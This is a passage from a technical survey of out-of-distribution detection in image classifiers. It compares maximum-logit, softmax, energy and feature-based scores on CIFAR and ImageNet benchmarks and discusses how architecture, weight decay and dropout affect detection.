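The motivation for this factor also conflicts with the idea that unfamiliar images produce weak features. Djurisic and colleagues start from an earlier finding that OOD images often cause abnormally high activations, and they reproduce it by averaging the features of 100 ImageNet and 100 nature photographs. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so the pattern may not hold for CIFAR networks.

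### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that unfamiliar images get low logits because they lack the features of known classes, rather than because the network detects something new. In training, a network learns features that help tell the known classes apart, such as wheels or fur. A new object activates fewer of the features with positive weights for any known class, so even its highest logit tends to be low.

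In one experiment, a DenseNet was trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. Images of the six known classes had about ten features with values above 1, while images of the four new classes had about six. Images of the new classes activated fewer features at every threshold except the very lowest. Earlier work with another network also found that the feature vectors of new classes were much shorter. The weak results for MaxNorm seem to conflict with these findings, but they come from CIFAR-100 networks and different OOD images.

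A second experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object, with eight known and seven new classes. They replaced each known object with a heavily blurred copy and recorded how every feature changed. A feature that weakened responds to the presence of the object, and one that strengthened responds to its absence. They then took the new-class image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its average for known images of the predicted class:

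| Weight for the predicted class | Effect of blurring the object | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Feature weakens | 6.23 |
| Negative | Feature strengthens | 1.11 |
| Positive | Feature strengthens | 0.05 |
| Negative | Feature weakens | 0.13 |

Most of the reduction comes from the first row, which covers features that normally support the predicted class but were weak or missing here. If the network had instead found parts that count against the class, the last row should have been large. Across all 857 images of new classes, the features in the first row explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. Their effect reversed for the new images with the highest logits, which activated the predicted class's features more strongly than an average known image did.

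Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features using only images of known objects. A feature that responds only to new objects would hardly change when a known object is blurred, so it would fall outside all four groups. The result shows that missing features matter a great deal, but it does not rule out a contribution from features that respond only to new objects.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis detector, because the detector gives weight to features irrelevant to the class in question. On the six-class CIFAR-10 task, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% and the Mahalanobis detector had 59.7%. But the advantage depends on the OOD set. With Zhang and Xiang's CIFAR-100 network, the maximum logit led by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on SVHN, and trailed by almost 15 on Textures.

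The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make the image look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects in PASCAL VOC lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. The network was already a weak detector on the unblurred images.

The third prediction was that training on more classes would produce more informative features. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes distinguished them from ten other classes with an AUROC of 75.7%. Training it on the remaining 80 classes as well raised the AUROC to 88.6%, even though the score was the maximum over only the original ten logits. However, adding the 80 classes also gave the network nine times as many training images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more classes from that of more data.

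The hypothesis also predicts that the maximum logit will miss new objects when the image contains familiar features. If a photograph shows a dog beside an unknown animal, the dog activates its usual features and the logit stays high. A new object can also share parts with a known class, as a CIFAR-100 bus shares wheels and windows with a CIFAR-10 truck. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network is likely to mistake the most similar new classes for known ones with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer also expect deliberate attacks to be easy, because an attacker needs to raise only one logit.

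*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. Each class has two main features, and an ID image contains at least one of them with a strength of 1 or more. An OOD image contains only traces of known features, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes, and each trace has a strength of at most 0.4. Traces of both features of one class total at most 0.8, so a network that responds equally to all features gives every OOD image a lower maximum logit than every ID image.

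This conclusion follows almost directly from the limit of 0.4, which rules out an OOD bus with fully visible truck wheels. In real networks, Lei and colleagues found that the maximum logit was higher on average for ID images than for each of six OOD sets, but some OOD images still had very high values. In their model, some familiar images also get low logits because a single network may learn only one of a class's two features. If 20% of images show one feature alone, about half of these show the one the network missed, so up to 10% of ID images could look unfamiliar to the network.

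### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence almost always rises far from the training data in ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers. Missing features therefore do not lower the logits of every unfamiliar input. The ResNets and DenseNets in most CIFAR experiments are ReLU networks.

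The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so the ReLUs divide the input space into a finite number of regions with one such function in each. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, crosses its last boundary at some point and then stays in one region, where the logits are:

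z(αx) = α V x + a

V and a are the fixed slopes and constants of that region. Unless two classes have the same slope along this line, the gap between their logits grows linearly with α. In a two-class example with slopes of 0.5 and 0.1, the slopes alone produce a gap of 4 at α = 10, which gives a top probability of 0.98. At α = 50 the gap is 20, and the top probability differs from 1 by about two in a billion.

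The maximum logit fails in the same way if the average logit stays near zero, because the highest slope is then positive. The features are also linear in α, so their length usually grows without limit while their direction converges. The cosines therefore approach fixed values, which need not be high. In this extreme case, the error comes from the features' length, so a cosine score may avoid it.

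Real photographs cannot go that far because pixel values have a fixed range. An image whose brightest value is 80% of the maximum can be scaled up by only a quarter before it leaves that range. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. SVHN and CIFAR images lie in the same range, so the theorem does not predict whether an SVHN image will have high or low logits. It is compatible with the average maximum logits quoted earlier, 5.51 for SVHN and 9.02 for CIFAR-10. The theorem does show that the design of a ReLU network does not, in general, prevent high logits on strange inputs. Hein and colleagues propose a training method for images that enforces low confidence far from the data, and report that it leaves the classification error about the same.

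### The objection in principle

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no change of score can fix detection from an ordinary classifier, because logits express how strongly an image supports one known class over another, not whether it belongs to any of them. A photograph with two known objects is in-distribution but leaves the label uncertain, while an unknown object may happen to have the features that distinguish one known class from another.

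The clearest example is a small network trained to separate CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as it had on real trucks. A ResNet-18 learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Two images with the same features also have the same logits, so every score in the earlier sections must give them the same value.

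Larger networks have similar problems. Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit and related scores of ImageNet classifiers performed close to chance on striped textures. They also trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images, its AUROC against new ImageNet classes stayed more than five points below 100%. They call this gap irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

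Li and colleagues also reject several proposed fixes. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. It correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. They also reject averaging over many plausible networks as a solution in principle, because with unlimited ID data the networks would all make the same predictions, even on OOD images. But CIFAR-sized training sets are far from that limit, and Zhang and Xiang raised the AUROC over eight OOD sets from about 89.3% to 91.6% by averaging the logits of two CIFAR-10 networks.

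The maximum logit depends on the size of the features as well as on uncertainty between labels, but this does not help detect dogs whose features in the network resemble those of cats. Detection from logits relies on an assumption about which unfamiliar images will occur, as does every alternative. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee results better than chance without such an assumption.

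In an example from Li and colleagues, ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using the exact ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86. Using −x instead gives 0.92, because OOD values tend to be higher than ID values, but it would give only 0.08 if the OOD mean were −2. Estimating the probability that an image is OOD, as Li and colleagues recommend, therefore also requires knowing something about the OOD images.

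Detection by maximum logit relies on the assumption that unfamiliar images lack most of the features of any one known class. This is least plausible for networks with two or three classes, which need few features, and Li and colleagues chose such networks for their CIFAR examples. They agree that pretraining on many classes usually improves detection, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. But some of that improvement has a simpler cause, since the AUROC against new ImageNet classes jumped for networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that contains those classes.

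Having more classes also does not by itself guarantee better detection. CIFAR-100 networks have ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 networks but lower AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark, perhaps because they are trained on only a tenth as many images of each class and classify them less accurately. Separating known and unknown images that share the same features requires changing the training or the data, not just the score.

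## Measured AUROC on the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN pairs

The ResNet-18 networks of OpenOOD v1.5 provide a common baseline for the logit scores. Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs, in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
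| MSP with a fitted temperature | 88.09 | 90.97 | 80.90 | 78.74 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 81.05 | 79.7 |
| Energy score | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of score hardly matters. The maximum logit is 0.5 points behind MSP on the near group and 0.4 points ahead on the far group, and both differences are about the size of the standard deviation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit leads MSP by 0.8 points on the near group, where runs differ by only about 0.1 points, and by 1.9 points on the far group. These differences are probably real. Fitting a temperature closes most of the near-group gap and half of the far-group gap. This is expected if the fitted temperature is above 1, because a higher temperature moves the softmax ranking towards that of the maximum logit.

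The AUROCs given earlier for the individual pairs, from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, match these group averages. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit scores 0.9 points below MSP against CIFAR-100 and 0.2 points above it against SVHN. That 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit scores above MSP by 0.7 points against CIFAR-10 and by 3.2 points against SVHN. The energy score should be close to the maximum logit on all four pairs, since the two scores' group averages differ by at most 0.14 points.

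More elaborate scores can do much worse on these networks. ASH sets small feature values to zero before computing the logits. It is one of the best detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a far-OOD AUROC of 95.74% compared with 89.57% for the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10 it reaches only 75.27% on the near group and 78.49% on the far group. GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, scores 54.90% and 57.55% on the same groups, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark.

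### Why the far group is harder for CIFAR-100 networks

A CIFAR-100 network has lower AUROCs than a CIFAR-10 network partly because it misclassifies more images. Suppose, for illustration, that correctly classified images score higher than OOD images in 89% of pairs, and misclassified images do so in 50%. At the OpenOOD networks' accuracies of 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and 77.25% on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs would be 87.1% and 80.1%, a seven-point gap due entirely to the difference in accuracy.

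With MSP, CIFAR-10 is about as hard to detect as SVHN, with an AUROC of 78.47% against 78.42%. The near-group average is higher, at 80.27%, because of Tiny ImageNet, which must score 82.07% to give that average. Errors on the training classes do not explain why the far group is harder than the near group, since both are compared with the same ID images.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested one of the OpenOOD networks on each set separately:

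| Score | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Places365 | Textures | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 68.0 |
| Maximum logit | 79.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| Energy score | 79.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 73.1 |

With MSP, AUROC averages 76.0% on the four far sets and 79.3% on the two near sets. MNIST's handwritten digits lower the far average most. Without MNIST, it rises to 78.6%, which closes four-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because textures and scenes are no easier to detect than CIFAR-10 objects. SVHN is the easiest of the six sets for this network.

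Another set of networks shows the same pattern. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained six architectures on CIFAR-100, three times each. MSP averaged 78.06% on the near group and 74.95% on the far group across all six. Their ResNet-18 scored 76.78% on MNIST and 82.70% on SVHN. Leaving out MNIST halves that network's gap between the groups, from 1.4 to 0.7 points.

MSP probably scores many digits too highly because it measures only how far one class leads the others. A white stroke on a black background may favour one of a hundred classes even if it produces small logits overall. The table fits this explanation, since replacing MSP with the maximum logit adds 4.5 points on MNIST and 2.9 on SVHN, but only 0.6 on CIFAR-10. The size of the logits thus contains information about the digits that the softmax discards, but not enough to make the far group easier than the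 near group, even for the maximum logit.

### The effect of the architecture

On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 83.2% for the maximum logit with the ResNet-18 and 79.1% with a wide ResNet (WRN-40-2). Against CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 scored 79.3% and the wide ResNet 78.9%. Architecture may not be the only cause of the difference on SVHN, because the wide ResNet came from a collection of robust models and was trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image. Each figure comes from a single trained network.

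Lee and Kang's comparison is cleaner because they trained every architecture the same way, for 200 epochs with cross-entropy loss, a weight decay of 0.0005, and no label smoothing or mixup. The table gives their averages over three runs, in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: MSP | CIFAR-10: max. logit | CIFAR-10: energy | SVHN: MSP | SVHN: max. logit | SVHN: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
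| WRN-28-10 | 81.64 | 81.72 | 81.83 | 81.74 | 78.67 | 79.82 | 80.27 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.60 | 78.41 | 78.91 | 78.91 | 78.56 | 79.55 | 79.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.05 | 79.59 | 80.04 | 79.95 | 82.70 | 84.65 | 85.19 |
| DenseNet-BC | 77.37 | 77.97 | 78.75 | 78.49 | 78.50 | 81.93 | 82.02 |
| VGG16-BN | 74.59 | 74.16 | 72.77 | 72.72 | 72.47 | 74.83 | 75.28 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.12 | 72.91 | 73.05 | 72.65 | 63.61 | 72.90 | 73.44 |

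Against CIFAR-10, ranking the networks by the AUROC of MSP gives almost the same order as ranking them by classification accuracy, with only the two ResNets out of order. Accuracy predicts AUROC less well on SVHN. The wide ResNet is the most accurate network, but the AUROC of its maximum logit on SVHN is almost five points lower than the ResNet-18's.

The benefit of the maximum logit also depends on the architecture. On SVHN, it ranges from 1.0 point for ResNet-34 to 9.3 points for MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit lowers the AUROC of VGG16 by 1.4 points. Replacing the maximum logit with the energy score changes AUROC by at most 0.54 points anywhere in the table.

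Even with the same architecture, the training recipe affects AUROC against SVHN more than against CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the maximum-logit AUROC against SVHN, averaged over three runs, is 81.65% in OpenOOD and 84.65% in Lee and Kang. Against CIFAR-10, the figures are 79.21% and 80.04%. The difference in training length may be responsible, but the two projects also prepared their data separately. A gain of two or three points on SVHN is therefore weak evidence for a new method unless its baseline comes from the same training code.

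Training can have a large effect on AUROC in ImageNet networks. Lee and Kang tested two public ResNet-50 checkpoints with the same architecture but different training recipes. Averaged over five OOD sets, the energy score's AUROC fell from 83.62% with the older recipe to 52.52%, near chance, with the newer one. The maximum logit's fell from 83.91% to 73.23%, while that of MSP, which is computed from the same logits, fell only from 81.14% to 77.50%.

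### Detectors that use the features

If SVHN images are hard to recognise from the logits, they may still stand out in the penultimate features. Three common detectors use those features in different ways:

- KNN measures the distance from an image's features to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images.
- Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the nearest class average, taking account of how much the training features vary in each direction.
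- ViM combines the energy score with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks, KNN beats the maximum logit on both near-OOD (90.64%) and far-OOD (92.96%) data. ViM scores 88.68% and 93.48%, respectively. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ViM averages 74.98% on near-OOD data, six points below the maximum logit, and 81.70% on far-OOD data, two points above it.

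Lee and Kang's results for single OOD sets show the same split. These are AUROCs in per cent for their CIFAR-100 networks:

| Network | CIFAR-10: KNN | CIFAR-10: ViM | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis++ | SVHN: KNN | SVHN: ViM | SVHN: Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 81.16 | 74.80 | 81.14 | 80.97 | 86.07 | 81.29 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.68 | 75.84 | 78.07 | 82.61 | 84.79 | 84.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.05 | 69.95 | 75.24 | 85.29 | 81.50 | 87.45 |
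| DenseNet-BC | 74.02 | 70.50 | 72.41 | 90.72 | 90.47 | 91.43 |
| VGG16-BN | 76.71 | 76.43 | 76.40 | 75.10 | 75.44 | 75.84 |
| MobileNetV2 | 67.93 | 71.41 | 61.73 | 81.10 | 88.83 | 88.56 |

The maximum logit beats all three detectors against CIFAR-10 on every network except VGG16, but KNN and Mahalanobis++ both beat it against SVHN on all six networks. Lee and Kang chose the settings of KNN and ViM on the test sets, which inflates the AUROC of both. They did not do this for Mahalanobis++, which still leads the maximum logit on SVHN by up to 15.7 points, with MobileNetV2.

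Much of Mahalanobis++'s strong performance comes from scaling the feature vectors to length 1. On the OpenOOD ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 55.8% against CIFAR-10 and 72.8% against SVHN for the original Mahalanobis detector, and 71.6% and 89.7% with scaled features. This agrees with the earlier result that feature length is a poor score in ordinary CIFAR-100 networks.

Their own detector, CORE, separates the features h into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class ŷ and a remainder:

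r = h − (h · w_ŷ / ‖w_ŷ‖²) w_ŷ

It averages the remainder r over the training images of each class, then measures the cosine between a new image's r and the average for its predicted class. The final score adds this cosine to the energy score after putting both on a common scale. r doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but it does affect the logits of all the other classes, so Yang and colleagues' description of r as the part that the classifier discards is true only for the predicted class.

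On CIFAR-100, CORE reaches 89.5% against SVHN, six points above the maximum logit, but 77.4% against CIFAR-10, two points below it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that the remainders of very similar images point in the same directions as those of the training classes. The cosine alone averages 75.3% over eight OOD sets, compared with 80.3% for the energy score and 82.1% for the two combined. On this network, the cosine adds useful information to the logits but is a poor substitute for them.

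### Large pre-trained networks

A much stronger network can raise AUROC on the near-OOD pair. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* raised it for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 85%, the best earlier result, to more than 96%, using Vision Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then adapted to CIFAR-100.

As with Li and colleagues' pre-trained networks, part of this gain may come from the model having already been trained on the "unknown" classes, since ImageNet-21k includes dogs, ships and trucks. That is an advantage in practice, but it makes the result weaker evidence about detecting objects that appear in neither training set.

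Pre-training also does not guarantee a good logit score. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the maximum logit gave an AUROC 3.5 points lower for Raina and Schmah's adapted ImageNet network than for the OpenOOD networks, which were trained from scratch. The OpenOOD networks had ten times as many CIFAR-10 training images, which may account for the difference.

Newer results on ImageNet are also mixed. Lee and Kang tested three networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The average AUROC of the maximum logit was 90.29% for ConvNeXtV2, 88.23% for SwinV2 and 78.55% for DeiT3, compared with 83.91% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++ exceeded 91% on all three pre-trained networks, so DeiT3's features contain information about OOD images that is missing from its maximum logit.

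Feature-based detectors can also perform poorly on transformers. With a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that KNN averaged an AUROC of 44.8%, worse than chance, when it could search only 1% of the training images. Searching all of them raised the average to 77.8%, still below the 80.4% of the maximum logit, which needs no training images.

### What the dataset pairs test

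CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but some of their classes are similar. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which a person might reasonably call trucks, and wolves and leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and cats. AUROC on this pair therefore partly measures whether a detector separates similar classes the same way as the people who labelled the images.

OOD images that are impossible to tell from the training classes can account for only a small part of the errors. If they made up a share q of the OOD images, a detector that ranked all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 − q/2. An AUROC of 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is therefore possible only if q is at most 8%, which would lower the AUROC by at most four points. A ResNet-18 with an AUROC of 79% loses 21 points, so most of its errors concern images that a better network can separate.

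Overlap has probably affected results on Tiny ImageNet too. OpenOOD removed the images that show CIFAR classes, but Lee and Kang kept them. MSP scores 82.07% on the cleaned set with the OpenOOD networks and 80.95% on the full set with Lee and Kang's ResNet-18, even though that ResNet-18 does better on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

A detector may recognise SVHN images as out-of-distribution without using any information about the objects in them. House-number crops have blurred edges, large areas of nearly uniform colour and little texture. A detector sensitive to these properties could reach a high AUROC on SVHN and still miss an unfamiliar animal.

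ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance, may be an example. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, its AUROC was 97.9% against SVHN but only 76.3% against CIFAR-10, three points below the maximum logit. It reached 99.0% on resized LSUN scenes, one of the two sets that OpenOOD leaves out because of visible artefacts, and only 76.2% on Places365 scenes. If it were detecting unfamiliar content, its AUROC should not differ this much between two sets of scenes.

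KNN shows a similar division on Lee and Kang's DenseNet, scoring between 90% and 92% on SVHN, MNIST and Textures, but 72.68% on Places365 and 74.02% on CIFAR-10. For KNN, Places365 behaves like a near-OOD set, although OpenOOD classes it as far-OOD. Low-level image properties are a likely reason, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of image content. A direct test would alter the colours, blur and texture of SVHN images while keeping the digits readable, and measure how the AUROC changes.

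### Detectors that learn to recognise the OOD set

A detector fitted on OOD examples can also fail by learning to recognise one particular dataset. The usual safeguard is to fit it on some images from an OOD set and test it on others. This shows that it has not memorised individual images, but not that it will work on OOD images from another source. Lee and Kang measured the difference in performance between unseen images from the same set and images from another source.

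They split the ID test images and each OOD set into halves. In the usual test, they fitted a detector on the first half of an OOD set, such as SVHN, and evaluated it on the second half. In the stricter test, they fitted the detector on the first halves of the other five OOD sets and evaluated it on the same second half. Both tests used the same ID images. They call the drop in AUROC from the usual test to the stricter one "inflation".

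As a reference, they used a score called VarRatio that has nothing to fit on OOD images. With d_c for the squared Mahalanobis distance between an image's scaled features and the average of class c, it is:

VarRatio = log(min_c d_c) − log(variance of d_c over the classes)

A high value means the image is far, and about equally far, from every class average, so it is probably OOD. The table gives averages over the six CIFAR-100 architectures and six OOD sets.

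| What the detector fits | AUROC, same OOD set | AUROC, new OOD set | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0 |
| One constant, chosen on Tiny ImageNet | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.01 |
| One constant, chosen on the set used for testing | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| 13 summary scores, linear combination | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| 13 summary scores, neural network | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
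| All the features, linear combination | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |

The linear combination of all the features seems to improve on VarRatio by almost 14 points, but on a new OOD set it is six points worse. On ImageNet, 2.5 points of the apparent 9.8-point gain remained. Choosing a single constant on a fixed validation set did no harm on either benchmark, which supports OpenOOD's practice of tuning settings this way. However, the CIFAR-100 validation set was also one of the six test sets in this experiment.

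The inflation depended more on whether the inputs showed which class each value belonged to than on the number of fitted values. In an ImageNet experiment, Lee and Kang kept the same 13 inputs and raised the number of fitted values from 13 to about 540,000, which added only 1.6 points of inflation. To see why class identity matters, suppose an image has distances of 2, 9 and 7 from the classes cat, ship and truck. A detector that receives them in this order can learn that SVHN images usually lie close to ships. If it receives them sorted, as 2, 7 and 9, it can learn only how the distances are spread.

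Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector to sorted and unsorted distances. On CIFAR-100, the inflation was 6.8 points with sorted distances and 16.8 with unsorted ones, and the unsorted version was worse on all six architectures. When they reduced both inputs to 13 dimensions, the inflation with unsorted distances was about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on SVHN. The effect therefore also occurs on sets that don't look very different from the training images.

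Their mathematical explanation treats each OOD set as a shift of the average features away from the ID data. Fitting a linear detector on the test set itself points it straight along that set's shift, Δ_t. Fitting it on other sets points it along their average shift, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t. If separation is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations, the loss is:

separation lost = ‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t)

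With a shift of length 2 and an angle of 60 degrees, the separation falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the AUROC from 92% to 76% for normally distributed scores with equal variance. Sorting the distances makes the shifts of different OOD sets more nearly parallel, which reduces the loss. Across 274 combinations of inputs and ImageNet networks, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. The formula assumes a linear detector and the same spread of features for ID and OOD images, so it applies only loosely to the neural-network detectors.

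MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score have no parameters fitted to OOD images. Like VarRatio, they give each image the same score under both tests, so their inflation is zero by definition. Lee and Kang's finding therefore does not undermine the AUROCs of these three scores. It also does not prove that the scores respond to unfamiliar content, because the blur or plain colours of house numbers can still raise a fixed score's AUROC.

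Inflation can also affect logits when a detector is fitted to them. Five of the 13 summary scores come from the logits, including the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits, and the combination of all 13 had an inflation of 4.8 points. Unlike these five summaries, the raw logits show which class produced each value, so by the same reasoning a detector fitted to all 100 of them would probably be more vulnerable, although Lee and Kang did not test this.

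Choosing between ready-made scores by their AUROC on one OOD set is a mild form of the same problem. With Lee and Kang's ResNet-18, Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC 2.8 points higher than the maximum logit on SVHN but 4.8 points lower on CIFAR-10.

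## Weight decay, dropout and spectral normalisation

Some training changes that engineers make for accuracy or stability also affect how well the logits separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, dropout switches off random units, and spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch its input.

### Weight decay and the mean logit

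Because cross-entropy gradients cancel when added over the classes, only weight decay changes s, the sum of the class weight vectors. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes it to:

s_new = (1 − ηλ) s

Momentum speeds up this shrinkage. The optimiser moves along a running total of past gradients, in which each gradient counts 0.9 times as much as the next one. A steady pull therefore builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its single-step size, and over a whole run s shrinks by a factor of about:

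exp(−10 λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps)

The OpenOOD recipe trains for 100 epochs of 391 steps each, with an average learning rate of 0.05. The exponent is 10 × 0.0005 × 39,100 × 0.05 = 9.8, so s shrinks to about 1/18,000 of its starting length. The factor of 10 comes from momentum, and without it s would shrink to 38% of its starting length.

An image's mean logit is s · h / K plus the average bias. After this much decay, s · h / K is practically zero, and the average bias can't affect AUROC because it is the same for every image. Ranking images by their maximum logit therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by the maximum minus the mean. This is derived from the recipe rather than taken from a reported experiment, but it can be checked by averaging a trained network's logits for each of some test images.

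Weight decay may not be necessary for this result. PyTorch's default starting weights are small. With ten classes and 512 features, an image whose feature vector has length 12 would typically start with a mean logit within about 0.1 of the average bias, and SGD without weight decay would leave s unchanged. Decay matters more if the starting weights are large. The argument also fails for Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so the gradients of the classes no longer cancel.

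### Weight decay and the size of the gaps

Weight decay also limits how far training can stretch the differences between logits. At a balance point, the pull of the loss on each w_k equals λ w_k. Taking the dot product with w_k and adding over the classes gives, with the biases left out:

λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖² = average over training images of (z_y − Σ_k p_k z_k)

The right-hand side is the correct class's logit minus the probability-weighted average logit. For correctly classified images, this difference approaches zero as the network becomes certain, so stronger decay stops the stretching earlier.

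In an idealised example with ten equally spaced classes, features of length 10 and all wrong classes equally probable, a weight decay of 0.0005 balances the loss when the correct logit exceeds the others by 10.0. Raising the decay to 0.005 reduces this gap to 7.9 and the maximum logit from 9.0 to 7.1.

If weight decay shrank every image's logits by the same factor, the AUROC of the maximum logit would stay the same. The AUROC of MSP could change, because shrinking the logits has the same effect as raising the temperature. Stronger decay should therefore bring the rankings of the two scores closer together. Whether either score improves depends on which features the network learns, which can't be predicted from the algebra.

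### An experiment on the last layer

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* includes a test that removes weight decay from the last layer only. The network is a wide ResNet whose class scores are cosines between features and class weights. The table gives its AUROCs in per cent, with resized Tiny ImageNet photographs as the OOD set:

| Fully connected layers at the end | Decay on the last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
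|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 95.16 | 91.30 |
| One | No | 97.66 | 95.84 |
| Two | Yes | 94.71 | 87.55 |
| Two | No | 89.90 | 86.96 |

Removing the decay helped the network with one final layer and hurt the one with two, by almost five points on CIFAR-10. The ablation has no standard deviations. In the main experiments, the network with one final layer and no decay varied by about 0.7 points between runs on this OOD set, so the 0.6-point difference in the last column could be chance. The other differences are probably real.

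These results are weak evidence about ordinary logits. A cosine does not depend on the length of the class weight vector, so weight decay cannot shrink the scores directly. Instead, it changes how fast the class directions turn. The gradient of a cosine is perpendicular to the weight vector and inversely proportional to its length, so a step that turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees would turn one of length 2 by only 1.4 degrees. Decay stops the vectors from lengthening and their directions from settling. The paper does not test this explanation or establish why the method works as well as it does.

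One could test how weight decay affects detection with the maximum logit by training the same ordinary network at several decay strengths and comparing AUROCs on SVHN and on the CIFAR set not used for training. The comparison would also need to include accuracy, which changes with the decay and could explain part of any difference in AUROC.

### Dropout during training

Dropout sets each unit to zero with probability q during training and divides the surviving units by 1 − q, so the average input to the next layer stays the same. When applied to the penultimate features, it adds noise to each logit with this variance:

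variance of z_k = (q / (1 − q)) × Σ_i (w_ki h_i)²

When q is 0.3, the noise in a logit of 8 has a standard deviation of 5.2 if the logit comes from a single feature, and 1.9 if eight features contribute 1 each. Noise that puts a wrong class ahead raises the loss, so dropout favours logits that draw on many features. By the familiarity hypothesis this should help detection, since an unfamiliar object that shares one feature with a known class would gain an eighth of the logit instead of all of it.

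A rough comparison of two papers shows no such benefit on SVHN. The scaled-cosine paper trained an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 without dropout and measured an MSP AUROC of 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over five runs. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) trained the same architecture with 30% dropout and measured 93.9% over three runs. The half-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Unlike the scaled-cosine paper, Berger and colleagues also held out a tenth of the training images and stopped training early. Wide ResNets usually place dropout inside their blocks, where the formula above applies only loosely.

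### Dropout at test time

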